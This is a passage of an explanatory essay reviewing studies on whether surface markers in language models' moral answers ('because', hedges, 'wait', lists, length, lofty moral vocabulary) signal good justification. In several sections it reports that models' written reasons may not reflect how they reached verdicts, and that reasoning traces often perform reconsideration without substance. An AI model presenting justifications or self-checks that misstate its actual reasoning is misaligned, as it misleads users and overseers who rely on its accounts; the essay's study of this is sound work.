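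The first test used 600 artificial items with claims such as "we should introduce carbon taxes". Changing "introduce" to "abolish" turns a supporting premise into an objection, so the right connective changes even though the premise stays the same. BERT, an early language model that predicts hidden words, predicted a connective with the right role in the argument 24 per cent of the time, and 89 per cent after training on similar items. A version trained only on items with a single premise scored 45 per cent, so some of the improvement came from learning the templates.

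Three people also rated 67 of the choices that models had made without this training. They judged whether each connective was grammatical and whether it had the right sense for the argument. For each rater, the two judgments were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.19. The raters also agreed less about sense (a kappa of 0.58) than about grammar (0.75). The sample was small and the items were meant to be tricky, but the ratings show that a grammatical connective can easily have the wrong sense for the argument.

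Rocha and colleagues then trained models to add connectives to whole texts. In the short argumentative texts, the share of units with a marker rose from 44 per cent to between 89 and 94 per cent, depending on the model. The added connectives helped a second program find claims and premises most consistently in these texts. They did not help with the student essays, and the results on hotel reviews were mixed. One reason was that the models put the same connective in front of different kinds of unit, so "because" was no longer a dependable sign of a premise.

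For anyone who scores justifications, the jump from 44 per cent matters more than the mixed results, because a model can double the share of marked claims and premises without being asked to improve its reasons.

### Fewer connectives in editorials

Professional writers may use fewer connectives where readers expect an argument. In *Using Discourse Connectives to Test Genre Bias in Masked Language Models*, Dorgeloh, Kawaletz and colleagues (2024) studied 81 arguments from *New York Times* editorials about Covid-19. These arguments are fairly close to moral text, since 19 of the claims concern what people should do and 4 judge something good or bad. The other 58 concern matters of fact.

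In 74 per cent of the arguments, no connective joined the claim to its premise. One editorial called for a mask mandate and gave the reason in a separate sentence, without "because". Dorgeloh and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that people who open an editorial already expect reasons. They also cite earlier experiments in which heavy marking alerted readers to an attempt to persuade them.

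Dorgeloh and colleagues tested the effect of expectation by hiding whatever stood between each claim and its premise. They compared the probability that a language model gave to 20 connectives with the probability it gave to 14 punctuation marks. After further training on 2,458 other editorials, BERT gave connectives a significantly lower probability than before. RoBERTa, a related model, showed no significant change. They attribute the difference to earlier training, because RoBERTa had already been trained on news articles, while BERT had been trained only on books and Wikipedia. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways.

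The students in Rocha and colleagues' data marked 73 per cent of their units, while the editorial writers marked 26 per cent of their arguments. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Rocha and colleagues counted any words in front of a unit as a marker, including "in my opinion", and Dorgeloh and colleagues chose their arguments by hand instead of sampling at random. Still, a scoring program that learned from student essays how many connectives to expect could easily penalize a professional editorial.

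### What later language models changed

Later models require less special training to handle connectives. Rocha and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 11 of the student essays. Without special training, it came fairly close to their trained models, and it beat them on whether a connective expressed the right general type of relation. A well-placed "therefore" may once have been evidence of a writer's skill, but it is much weaker evidence now that any recent model can supply one.

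Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, also let researchers compare the links in a text with the computation behind it. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 1,260 step-by-step texts from five models, including two ordinary models for comparison. The tasks were mathematics problems, science questions and debate statements, such as one on banning flag burning. They used language models to map which earlier steps each step drew on, and checked part of the mapping by hand.

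For one model's mathematics, they compared this map with a measure of actual influence, which hides an earlier step and records how much the model's predictions for a later step change. The measure did not predict the links in the text significantly better than assuming that each step depends on the ones just before it. Either the wording doesn't reflect how the model reached its later steps, or the measure is too crude to show that it does, since the distance between steps strongly affects the result. On this evidence, "therefore" is a poor guide to whether a justification is faithful.

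Lee and colleagues also found that, in the reasoning models, 79.6 per cent of wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, 14.4 per cent led to a wrong answer and 6.0 per cent led to a correct one. In that last group, the text presents a false statement as support for a true conclusion. Likewise, the nurse can't assume that the reason given for a correct verdict is true.

In the debate texts, models also tended to list separate points for their position, while in mathematics they built one inference on another. A moral answer with few uses of "therefore" may contain several independent reasons rather than a chain of inferences.

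### What "because" is worth

A "because" or "therefore" in a moral answer is good evidence that the writer is offering one statement as a reason for another, but it does little to show that the reason is good or that the writer has noticed the principle the inference depends on.

A defender of connectives can reply that giving a reason is useful in itself, since anyone who writes "because" has to finish the sentence, and readers can check what follows. The unsound answer's reason, "because honest nurses report errors", is weak, but the nurse can question it, which a bare verdict would not have allowed. Asking a model for a "because" with every verdict could therefore make its mistakes easier to find, even if the model made just as many.

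This works only if the writer completes the sentence with something readers can check. "Because it is the right thing to do" is grammatical but gives no reason. The editorials show that writers can also give reasons without the word. A rubric that rewards specific reasons gets the benefit the defender has in mind, while one that rewards the connective also rewards empty uses of it.

The order of the reason and the verdict also matters, because a language model writes from left to right. In "The nurse should tell the doctor because the patient may bleed", the model writes the verdict first, so the written reason can't have influenced it, though earlier reasoning that the user doesn't see may have. In "The patient may bleed, so the nurse should tell the doctor", the written reason could have influenced the verdict, although the model may have settled on the verdict before writing the reason.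 The nurse can check the reason in either case, but neither order shows that the model reached its verdict for that reason.

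## Hedges, concessions and signals of reconsideration

Words such as "because" present a reason as support for a verdict, whereas "perhaps" makes a claim less certain, "however" introduces a point against it, and "wait" suggests that the writer is about to reconsider. Readers may take these last three as signs of careful thought, since careful people qualify their claims and change their minds, but people also hedge to avoid committing to a position.

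### What a hedge can do

A hedge can express real uncertainty about what is right. An answer to the nurse might end, "I am unsure whether you should first give your colleague ten minutes to report himself, because that would be fairer to him but would leave the patient unwatched for longer." The nurse learns which two considerations are closely balanced, and she can use what she knows about her colleague to decide between them.

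A hedge can also narrow a claim to what the premises support. A writer who is sure of the ethics but doesn't know whether the doctor has already heard about the double dose might say that the nurse should "probably" report it.

Finally, a hedge can let a model avoid taking a position. "There may be good arguments on both sides, and perhaps she should do what feels right to her" names no argument, gives the nurse nothing to act on and would fit almost any dilemma.

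A program that counts hedges would treat genuine and performed hesitancy alike. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), which proposes a way to measure mismatches between rhetoric and evidence in model outputs, reports that hedge words are precise signs of uncertainty but that detecting them depends heavily on the kind of text. It adds that earlier work doesn't separate performed hesitancy from genuine hesitancy.

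Asking a model the same question several times is one way to look for genuine uncertainty. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* did this with 2,939 everyday disputes. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1 per cent of them, and DeepSeek V3 did so in 86.6 per cent. This measure doesn't depend on wording, but it can miss uncertainty, because a writer who is only 60 per cent sure may still give the same answer every time.

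### Questioning a model about its verdict

Henselmans and colleagues counted hedges in text where models had to defend a moral verdict. Their method uses argumentation schemes, common patterns of everyday reasoning that the philosopher Douglas Walton and his co-authors catalogued. Each scheme has critical questions about its usual weak points.

Suppose a model tells the nurse to report the double dose because doing so protects the patient. This is value-based practical reasoning, in which one should take an action because it promotes something of value. A critic can ask whether another action would protect the patient equally well, or whether reporting would sacrifice something else of value, such as the promise.

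The procedure has four steps.

1. A model reads a dilemma and gives a verdict in its own words. The researchers separate the reasoning that came before the verdict from the justification presented to the user.
2. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, picks the scheme that best fits each text, normally from a list of 13, and rewrites the scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The first model answers the questions, and these answers make up its defence.
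4. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the defence.

The judges decided whether each answer fully met, partly met or failed Govier's conditions, the third of which was labelled "grounds". They then scored the whole defence, including its "sufficiency", meaning whether it dealt adequately with the questions taken together. All scores run from 0 to 1.

Henselmans and colleagues gave nine models 200 dilemmas in which neither option was clearly better. Each model produced two texts per dilemma, and two judges scored each text, which would have given 7,200 sets of scores. Of these, 400 were missing because GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted and another 22 because of refusals and technical faults, leaving 6,778.

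The models' defenses were fairly good, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.89. They were almost never irrelevant. When they failed, it was nearly always on grounds or sufficiency, so the failed defenses tended to be relevant but not enough to support the verdict.

The reasoning before a verdict was slightly easier to defend than the justification after it, by 0.027 on grounds and 0.023 on sufficiency. This may be because models had both texts when defending the reasoning, but only the justification when defending the justification. For each model, the two texts also used different argument schemes in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 per cent of the reasoning and 16 per cent of the justifications. The markers a user sees may therefore belong to a different argument from the one the model first wrote.

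### Hedges in weak and strong defences

Henselmans and colleagues counted words from four groups in the models' answers to the critical questions to find out what the weak defences had in common. The table compares defences that scored below 0.5 with the rest, first on grounds and then on sufficiency.

| Marker | Examples | Weak grounds / others | Low sufficiency / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic modals, per 1,000 words | may, might, could, perhaps, seems | 13.4 / 8.8 | 12.6 / 8.7 |
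| First-person doubt, share of defences with at least one | I think, I believe, unclear | 27.1% / 18.7% | 34.4% / 17.5% |
| Contrastive connectives, per 1,000 words | however, although, whereas | 2.4 / 2.2 | 1.6 / 2.3 |
| Frequency and scope, per 1,000 words | often, usually, depends | 2.1 / 2.1 | 2.1 / 2.1 |

The clearest difference is in epistemic modals, which present something as possible instead of certain. A 750-word defence with weak grounds would contain about 10, compared with about 7 in other defences of that length. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the median was 738 words for weakly grounded defences and 767 for those with the highest scores.

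Contrastive connectives were slightly more common where grounds were weak but rarer where sufficiency was low. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that "however" may qualify the writer's own claim within a single answer, but show engagement with counterarguments across a whole defence. That fits the nurse's case, where "however" can introduce either a retreat or a reply. The differences are tiny, though. In a 750-word defence, the difference linked to sufficiency is about half a connective, so a reader couldn't use it to judge a particular answer.

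The extremely small p-values for several of these differences overstate the evidence. Two judges scored each of the 3,389 defences, and the tests treat the resulting 6,778 sets of scores as independent observations. The same 200 dilemmas also recur for every model. The gap in modals is large enough that it would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but the small gap in contrastive connectives on grounds might not.

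The study also provides no evidence about causal connectives, because none of its four lists includes "because", "so" or "therefore". The program counted "may" and "could" regardless of meaning, so it included uses that are not hedges, such as "the nurse could phone the pharmacist", where "could" expresses an ability. Henselmans and colleagues see no evident reason for such uses to be more common in weak defences, but they might be, because a model that is asked about alternatives and has no good reply may fill its answer with things the nurse could do instead.

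### Which models wrote the weak defences

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 account for 67.8 per cent of the failures. They failed at least one criterion in 54.8 and 50.6 per cent of their scored defences respectively, while the other seven models ranged from 1.0 to 12.8 per cent. If these two models write "may" and "perhaps" more than the others on every dilemma, weak defences will contain more hedges even if hedging is unrelated to quality within any single model.

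Claude's higher use of modals can't by itself explain the result for grounds. Claude used 10.6 modals per 1,000 words and the other eight models combined used 9.0, a much smaller gap than the one between 13.4 and 8.8.

Llama is harder to rule out as the source of the gap. Its average score for grounds was below 0.5, while every other model averaged at least 0.60, so Llama probably wrote a large share of the weakly grounded defences. Henselmans and colleagues give no separate hedging rate for it. If Llama used about 13 modals per 1,000 words on every question, it could produce much of the gap by itself, and the combined figure for the eight models would still be near 9.0. Llama also often failed to follow the required answer format, so the program treated its whole first reply as reasoning, which partly explains its low scores.

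Claude has more influence on the sufficiency results, because about half of its defences failed that criterion. First-person doubt appeared in 34.8 per cent of Claude's defences and 17.4 per cent of the others', almost the same percentages as the table gives for defences with low and higher sufficiency. Phrases such as "I think" may therefore partly indicate that Claude wrote the text. Comparing weak and strong defences by the same model would show how much of each association remains.

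### What the judges penalised

Judge models assigned the scores, and they may mark down hedged wording regardless of its content. The two judges agreed 89.6 per cent of the time on whether a defence had failed, but only 18.2 per cent of defences failed. Two judges who flagged defences at random at that rate would agree about 70 per cent of the time, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.65. Most of the disagreement concerned Claude and Llama, which also produced most of the failures.

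Claude was also judging its own defences. GPT-5.4 failed them on sufficiency at essentially the same rate, so the low scores are not due only to Claude judging itself. This agreement doesn't show that the scores are right, since both judges may penalise hedging for the same reason.

Narrowing a claim can improve an argument and still lower its score. Suppose a model first says that a nurse must tell the doctor at once, and a critical question asks whether her colleague could do so just as quickly. The model replies, "Perhaps he could. If he tells the doctor in the next few minutes, she need not break her promise." The new verdict is better supported than the old one. But the judge scores the reply on how well it defends the original text, and it is a weak defence of the claim that the nurse must tell the doctor at once.

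Henselmans and colleagues accept that conceding a point can be legitimate. They cite Walton's view that arguers should revise their positions when new considerations come up. They also cite a warning by Walton and Erik Krabbe that a dialogue becomes pointless if someone evades every commitment or never retracts anything. They acknowledge that their rubric records whether a claim has become narrower, but not whether the narrowing was justified.

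Even so, they describe the pattern in their data as evasion rather than principled concession. The evidence for this is thin. Only 2.1 per cent of the scored defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument, which shows that models usually qualified their claims without giving them up. A careful arguer could do that as well as an evasive one. A search for open concessions such as "you're right" and "on reflection" didn't help distinguish the two, because 96.7 per cent of the defences contained none.

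They also point out that the dilemmas have no audience. In a real conversation, the person affected can accept or reject a concession, and conceding something may be how two people reach agreement. Henselmans and colleagues therefore recommend tests that give the model a role and include someone with a stake in the decision. If the nurse's colleague were part of the exchange, he could say whether he was willing to go to the doctor, which would settle whether the "perhaps" became a plan or was dropped.

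### Small changes of tone, large changes of verdict

Another way to study hedging is to keep the dilemma the same and change how someone tells it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* took disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A language model rewrote each dispute in eleven ways, such as by retelling it in the third person or adding a sentence in which the narrator admits fault. Four other models then gave a verdict and a one-paragraph explanation for every version.

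The study measured tone by subtracting hedges from words that express confidence:

net stance = (confident words − hedges) / total words × 100.

Words such as "clearly" and "definitely" count as confident, and words such as "seems", "might" and "perhaps" count as hedges. The score can rise because a text has more confident words or fewer hedges.

Retelling a dispute in the third person changed 27.3 per cent of the verdicts but raised net stance by only 0.082. The explanations averaged about 90 words, so this is one more confident word, or one fewer hedge, in roughly every 13 explanations. The study treats this as a substantial shift towards confident language. No other change moved the score as much, but someone reading a single explanation would not notice the difference. The average could also hide bigger shifts in the cases where the verdict changed.

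When the narrator added a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the explanations became slightly more confident, by 0.031, and the models became slightly more likely to blame the narrator. The sentence adds no fact about what happened. A confident tone is therefore poor evidence that a verdict in the nurse's case would stay the same if her story were told differently.

### "But wait" in moral reasoning

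The traces that reasoning models write before answering often contain phrases such as "but wait" or "am I being too harsh?" The same study examined 9,831 traces from three models, covering 1,200 versions of the disputes under three prompt formats. A judge model checked the traces for verification (any attempt by a model to test its own view) and graded it as strong or weak.

Strong verification considers an alternative in a way that could plausibly change the verdict, for example by making the best case for the person about to be blamed or checking whether the same standard would also condemn the other side. Weak verification sounds like reconsideration but has no real chance of changing the verdict. The judge model also recorded early commitment, where a trace leans towards a verdict in the first third of its analysis, before properly considering both sides.

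| Model | Strong verification | Weak verification | Either kind | Early commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 14.0% | 72.0% | 86.0% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21.5% | 64.1% | 85.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 50.0% | 35.1% | 85.1% | 51.2% |

The three models' traces contain verification at similar rates but differ greatly in how often it is strong. QwQ-32B also hedged the most, with 3.91 hedges per 100 words, and often cycled through alternatives with "but wait" without settling on a consistent conclusion. The study calls this a "surface-substance gap". In these models' traces, the amount of apparent reconsideration is a misleading measure of how much took place.

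The grades are uncertain. It is hard to judge whether a second thought could plausibly have changed a verdict, and the judge model's agreement with people on strong versus weak was moderate (a kappa of 0.58 in one check and 0.66 in another). The study also gives two figures for how many traces contain any verification, 45.8 per cent in the main text and 85.6 per cent in an appendix.

The discrepancy affects the study's conclusion that difficult disputes prompt verification. The evidence for this is that when one model verified its view of a dispute, the others did so on the same dispute 85.2 per cent of the time. That is strong evidence if the overall verification rate is 45.8 per cent, but if the rate is 85.6 per cent, the models coincided no more often than chance would predict.

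Other results do suggest that verification is a sign of difficulty. When a model verified its view under all three prompt formats, its verdicts agreed across the formats 37.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent when it verified under none of them. Finely balanced disputes probably lead to both verification and unstable verdicts, and it's unlikely that checking made the verdicts worse. The same could be true of hedges in the defences that Henselmans and colleagues studied, because a hard critical question may lead to both hedging and a low score.

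The link between shallow verification and unstable verdicts is weaker. When the dispute or the prompt changed, QwQ-32B changed its verdict 22.9 per cent of the time, compared with 17.2 to 18.7 per cent for the other reasoning models. But its verdicts agreed across all three prompt formats 64.0 per cent of the time, slightly more often than DeepSeek R1's, at 61.3 per cent. A model can also be perfectly stable and still have poor judgment, for example if it always blames the narrator.

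### Changing course in mathematics and puzzles

In mathematics, it can be checked whether reconsidering leads to better answers. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied more than a million traces from models working on mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles. Their definition of a change of course is also useful for moral text, although they studied none.

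To count as reconsideration, a trace had to contain both an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and a material revision, such as rejecting an earlier hypothesis or switching to another method. A bare "but", "however" or "therefore" didn't qualify as a cue, and neither did "maybe", "perhaps" or "I think". A judge model, GPT-4o, applied the definition and defaulted to no in unclear cases. On 20 examples, its labels agreed well with the majority view of human volunteers (a kappa of 0.79), although the volunteers agreed less well with one another (0.42 on average).

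By this definition, changes of course were rare and usually went with wrong answers.

| Task and model | Traces with a change of course | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.50% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1-8B | 5.04% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| Crosswords, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.22% | 20.1% | 9.6% |

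On the sliding-block puzzles, the model solved almost nothing either way. The mathematics results partly reflect difficulty, because models change course more on problems they are likely to get wrong. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the smallest model's deficit shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. The advantage in crosswords shrank to about 3 points and was no longer statistically significant. These models are small and well behind those of late 2026, so the exact figures may not carry over.

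In 100 mathematics traces without any cue word, human annotators found none in which the model changed its approach. For these traces, the absence of "wait" was therefore good evidence that the model had kept its first approach, but a "wait" showed only that a trace was worth a closer look. The cue can also come from the instructions, as in the crossword prompt, which told the model to begin with "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed.

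The researchers got mixed results when they added a request to reconsider after a model's first attempt. The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 55.1 to 61.1 per cent on a smaller sample, but Llama's fell from 44.2 to 40.0 per cent. Even the smallest model changed 23,500 correct answers to wrong ones while correcting 50,574.

The two-part definition also applies to the nurse's case. The answer "Wait, I should consider the promise. Still, she should tell the doctor" has a cue but no revision. The answer "The patient looks well, so she can keep quiet. Wait, bleeding can start hours after the dose, so looking well proves little. She should tell the doctor" has both, and the reader can see which fact changed the verdict.

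Ethical cases have no answer key. The conclusion in a trace could just as easily change from "tell the doctor" to "keep quiet" because the colleague is a kind man who has had a hard week. That is also a material revision, and only assessing the new reason can show that it is a change for the worse.

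## Lists, length and elevated moral vocabulary

Numbered points, great length and words such as "dignity" are also surface markers that can make a moral answer look well reasoned.

### What a list leaves out

A list presents its points as separate and often suggests that together they cover the subject. In *Strategic Stories* (1998), a paper on business planning, Shaw, Brown and Bromiley argue that a list can show only sequence, priority or membership in the same set, and only one at a time. One plan they discuss aims to raise market share, profits and the number of new products, but leaves unclear whether new products should bring in the profits or the profits should pay for new products.

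A list of moral considerations can have the same gap. In prose, a short weighing of the nurse's two duties might read: "The nurse promised to keep quiet, and her colleague will trust her less if she breaks her word. But she can win back his trust, whereas the patient may not survive a bleed, so she should tell the doctor." A model might turn this into bullets:

- The nurse promised to keep quiet.
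- Her colleague will trust her less if she breaks her word.
- The patient may bleed.
- The nurse should tell the doctor.

The bullets omit the comparison between a harm she can repair and one she may not be able to. Without it, someone could change the last bullet to "The nurse should keep quiet" and the list would read just as well. The same change to the prose version would leave a conclusion that obviously doesn't follow.

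The list format doesn't prevent weighing, since a writer could restore the comparison in a fifth bullet, but it makes the omission harder to notice. Shaw and colleagues warn that joining bullets with "and then" doesn't solve the problem, because the writer has to rethink how the points relate. Putting "however" between the nurse's bullets wouldn't solve it either. Shaw and colleagues base their warning on long experience of reading plans at the manufacturer 3M, not on an experiment.

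### Where a list helps

A list is more useful when an argument depends on several steps and the reader wants to check each one.

1. A nurse should break a promise of silence if keeping it would leave a patient in serious danger.
2. The double dose puts this patient in serious danger.
3. Nobody will watch for bleeding unless the nurse speaks.
4. So she should break her promise and tell the doctor.

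The nurse can ask a pharmacist about step 2 and her colleague about step 3. If the colleague has already told the doctor, step 3 is false and the conclusion no longer follows. The list also includes the principle, which prose often leaves out. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* similarly recommends lists for instructions to a model when the order or completeness of the steps matters.

Numbering the steps of an argument doesn't show that the argument needs every step. A list of four independent reasons would look the same, but if one were false, the other three would be unaffected. The reader has to work out from the content which kind of list it is.

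Most research on lists and language models does not examine whether lists are a sign of good ethical justification. *EffGen* (2026) studied bullets in the prompt rather than in the answer, and found that putting a model's instructions in bullets instead of a paragraph raised accuracy from 52.3 to 58.1 per cent for a very small model and from 76.8 to 78.4 per cent for a larger one. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual recall, found that extended reasoning could make a model more accurate but worse at producing the requested list format.

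*CLEAR* (2025) examined arguments that language models had rewritten. In a manual check of 10 texts from each dataset, Llama 3.1 sometimes used bullets when the original text suited them. It also left individual points poorly connected and didn't appear to check their logic. One original argument was that GPS trackers could confuse self-driving cars into driving down stairs, and the rewrite didn't explain how. The poor connections also occurred between ordinary paragraphs, so the bullets may not have caused them.

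None of these three studies tested moral justification. No published experiment seems to have compared how well readers judge the same moral reasons presented as a list and as prose.

The closest evidence from moral text comes from Zhu and Lazar, who compared models' lists of criteria with philosophers' lists. Across 100 cases, 5,748 considerations appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 only in the philosophers'. Zhu and Lazar argue, however, that moral reasoning is a matter of organising considerations rather than naming as many as possible.

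### Length

A long answer to the nurse could explain how long the drug stays active, or it could spend a paragraph on the importance of honesty in medicine.

Small models with long thinking traces did well on *MoReBench* until its developers corrected for length. Scores on different kinds of criteria give some idea of what the extra text contained. GPT-oss-20b met 55.9 per cent of the criteria on identifying considerations, while the larger GPT-oss-120b met 48.8 per cent. If the smaller model's longer traces had merely mentioned more considerations, its lead should have shrunk on the criteria about weighing them, but it was slightly larger, at 54.5 to 47.0 per cent.

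Writing longer responses may have helped the smaller model weigh the considerations. Or length may have raised both scores in the same way, since a response can meet some of the weighing criteria just by mentioning a consequence.

A long answer can also omit important content. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) compared model answers about hardware-design code with accepted answers from human experts. It flagged 69.1 per cent of the model answers as verbose, against 5.8 per cent of the human ones. Yet 49.0 per cent of the model answers didn't fully cover the accepted answer's content. The model answers were still preferred for readability on 58.3 per cent of questions, and the human answers on 35.1 per cent.

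Incomplete coverage isn't always an error, because a different solution may also work. The same is true of moral reasons. In medicine, *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) also concluded that length is a poor indicator of performance. Length is therefore weak evidence of quality even before anyone rewards it. Zhu and Lazar cite earlier work showing that later training affects the length and format of models' answers.

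### Counting moral words

Counts of words such as "rights", "dignity" and "autonomy" depend on a text's length, as counts of bullets do, although the words seem more informative because they name things that can matter morally. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used a dictionary to find moral words in models' explanations, then repeated the analysis with Mformer, a classifier that estimates the likelihood that a text expresses each of several moral values. The two methods gave consistent patterns, which suggests that length did not cause them. Neither method measures the quality of the explanations.

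The language of the prompt can also affect how much moral vocabulary a model uses. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models the same military scenarios in several languages, using prompts with no moral vocabulary. In one scenario, Claude Opus averaged 1.0 moral terms per response in Japanese and 0.2 in English. The comparison is rough, because the researchers chose the keywords after reading the responses, and moral terms don't correspond exactly across languages. In the same scenario, 80 per cent of the Japanese responses mentioned defeat and presented restraint as accepting it, compared with 3 per cent of the English ones. The extra moral terms may therefore have accompanied a real difference in reasoning, but the count alone couldn't have shown that.

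Moral language can also replace reasoning. In one *MoReBench* example, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote only that it should "provide a balanced analysis that considers multiple ethical frameworks" and practical solutions. A much smaller model, Qwen3-30B, went straight to possible solutions and their consequences.

### Kohlberg's stages and "moral ventriloquism"

Evaluators can go beyond counting words by classifying the kind of reason a response gives. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed in 1969 that moral reasoning develops through six stages. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) describes his theory as contested but still influential.

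In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied Kohlberg's stages to 13 language models, using six classic dilemmas, including one about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife. The models answered directly, reasoned step by step or took the role of a moral philosopher. Judge models then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 responses. The table groups the results by Kohlberg's three levels and gives a reason at each level for telling the doctor.

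| Level | What the reasoning appeals to | Example | Model responses | People, as estimated in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional (Stages 1–2) | Punishment and self-interest | The nurse could lose her job if someone finds out. | 1% | About 15% |
| Conventional (Stages 3–4) | Social expectations, rules and law | Hospital rules require nurses to report errors. | 13% | About 65% |
| Post-conventional (Stages 5–6) | Abstract principles and universal ethics | Every patient has a right to protection from avoidable harm. | 86% | About 20% |

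The figure of 86 per cent may be too low. Kasat and colleagues report elsewhere that only two models gave Stage 4 responses, about 11 per cent of the time each, and that almost no responses fell below Stage 4. This would put about 98 per cent of all responses at the top two stages.

Researchers have proposed a hypothesis they call "moral ventriloquism", in which training teaches models the phrasing of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it in people. They accept that the responses they studied can't prove this. They also acknowledge that their reasoning may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages resemble the kind of answer that developers train models to give.

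The stages don't measure cogency. "Human dignity demands honesty, so the nurse should tell the doctor" would probably count as post-conventional, but it leaves out the patient entirely, just as the unsound answer does. The reason about hospital rules belongs to a lower stage, yet the nurse could easily check it.

Kasat and colleagues also found that models reasoned at nearly the same stage on every dilemma, and they describe the responses as "logically indistinguishable". That description is too strong, because two answers can both appeal to rights and still identify different rights, weigh them differently and reach opposite verdicts about breaking a promise.

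### Whether length and complexity predicted the stage

Kasat and colleagues tested whether eight features of the responses, including length and syntactic complexity, predicted a model's average Kohlberg stage. Neither length nor complexity correlated significantly with it, and the researchers concluded that elaborate language doesn't predict moral sophistication in Kohlberg's sense.

The test was too weak to support that conclusion. With only 13 models, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the test would usually miss a moderate one. The regression combined eight predictors and accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in average stage, but it wasn't significant (p = 0.183), because eight predictors can fit 13 averages closely by chance. Length and number of sentences were so strongly correlated (r = 0.93) that the regression could hardly separate their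 effects.

Every model's average lay between 5.00 and 6.00, so there was little variation to predict. A feature that distinguishes Stage 2 from Stage 5 might not distinguish Stage 5 from Stage 6.

In an appendix to the same study, however, syntactic complexity did correlate with stage (r = 0.55, p < 0.01). Among 13 models, a correlation of that size would have a p-value of about 0.05, so this analysis may have used individual responses, or one of the figures may be wrong. The study leaves open whether longer or more complex responses get higher stages.

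The judge models may also have classified responses by their vocabulary. For nearly all the models tested, every Stage 6 response contained keywords typical of that stage. This would happen either if the judges relied on those words or if principled arguments naturally use them. Three judge models gave similar average stages, from 5.35 to 5.47, but they could share the same bias. Kasat and colleagues recommend checking the classifications against human ones.

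Qwen3-30B Coder provides some evidence against a simple vocabulary effect. The model, trained mainly for programming, used noticeably fewer moral words than the general-purpose models, but its average stage score of 5.33 was higher than those of six other models, including the similarly sized Qwen3-32B. Kasat and colleagues nevertheless say that it had lower stage scores, and they take this as support for their hypothesis. A better test would be to rewrite the same responses in plainer words and check whether the judges still assign them the same stages.

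### When the reasons and the action don't match

Kasat and colleagues report that some models showed "moral decoupling", their term for when a model gives high-stage reasons for a choice they consider typical of a lower stage. Overall, reasons and choices were fairly closely associated (Cramér's V of 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1). The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B.

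If the reasons in a model's output support one action but the output recommends another, the justification fails, however principled it sounds. A clear example is "A patient's life outweighs any promise, so the nurse should keep quiet."

It is less clear that the study measured this. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at the same stage can defend opposite actions. In one analysis, Kasat and colleagues expected post-conventional reasoning to go with breaking rules. But a model could keep a promise on principle, or tell a patient the truth because the patient has a right to know. Nearly all the models followed the rule in the dilemma about a doctor telling the truth, and nearly all broke it in the dilemmas about stolen food and a broken promise. The action depended mainly on the dilemma, so a mismatch between stage and action need not be a contradiction. Showing a contradiction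 requires checking whether the stated reasons support the chosen action.

### Meaningless items in the Defining Issues Test

Psychologists have long known that people can repeat impressive moral language. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) point out in *DIT2* that Kohlberg's interviewees talked like the philosopher John Rawls, while those of his critic Carol Gilligan talked like feminists. They suggest that people asked to explain a moral judgment may repeat what they have understood psychologists to be saying.

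The Defining Issues Test, first published in 1974, asks people to recognise important considerations instead of explaining their own. Each dilemma comes with 12 short questions, which the person rates for importance before ranking the top four. The traditional score is the percentage of preference given to post-conventional questions. The 1999 version has five dilemmas and is now the most commonly used, according to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

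Scores on this test complicate the comparison between models and people. On the original version, ninth-grade pupils averaged 23.0, final-year college students 33.7, and graduate and professional students 53.9. Choosing a principled consideration is easier than producing one, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the 20 per cent that Kasat and colleagues give for people, but they do show how much the human figure depends on the method and the group. Kasat and colleagues also attribute their human baseline partly to the Moral Machine experiment, which recorded whose lives people wanted self-driving cars to spare and did not measure Kohlberg's stages.

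Recognition tests have a different problem, because people may choose items that sound lofty without considering what they mean. Rest and colleagues therefore included meaningless items with complex syntax or impressive wording. In one dilemma, a father considers stealing food for his starving family, and one of the items is "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" This item is evidently meaningless, although the published sample doesn't label it that way. Another item, about what values will be the basis for social cooperation, is just as abstract but does mean something.

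The meaningless items have their own score, which researchers use to identify people whose moral judgment results they don't trust. It doesn't lower those results. A meaningless item adds four points if the person ranks it most important, three if second, two if third and one if fourth. Under the older rule, researchers discarded the whole questionnaire if the total was 8 or more, and the 1999 rule raised the limit to more than 10. Someone who ranked a meaningless item first in two dilemmas would score 8, so only the older rule would exclude them.

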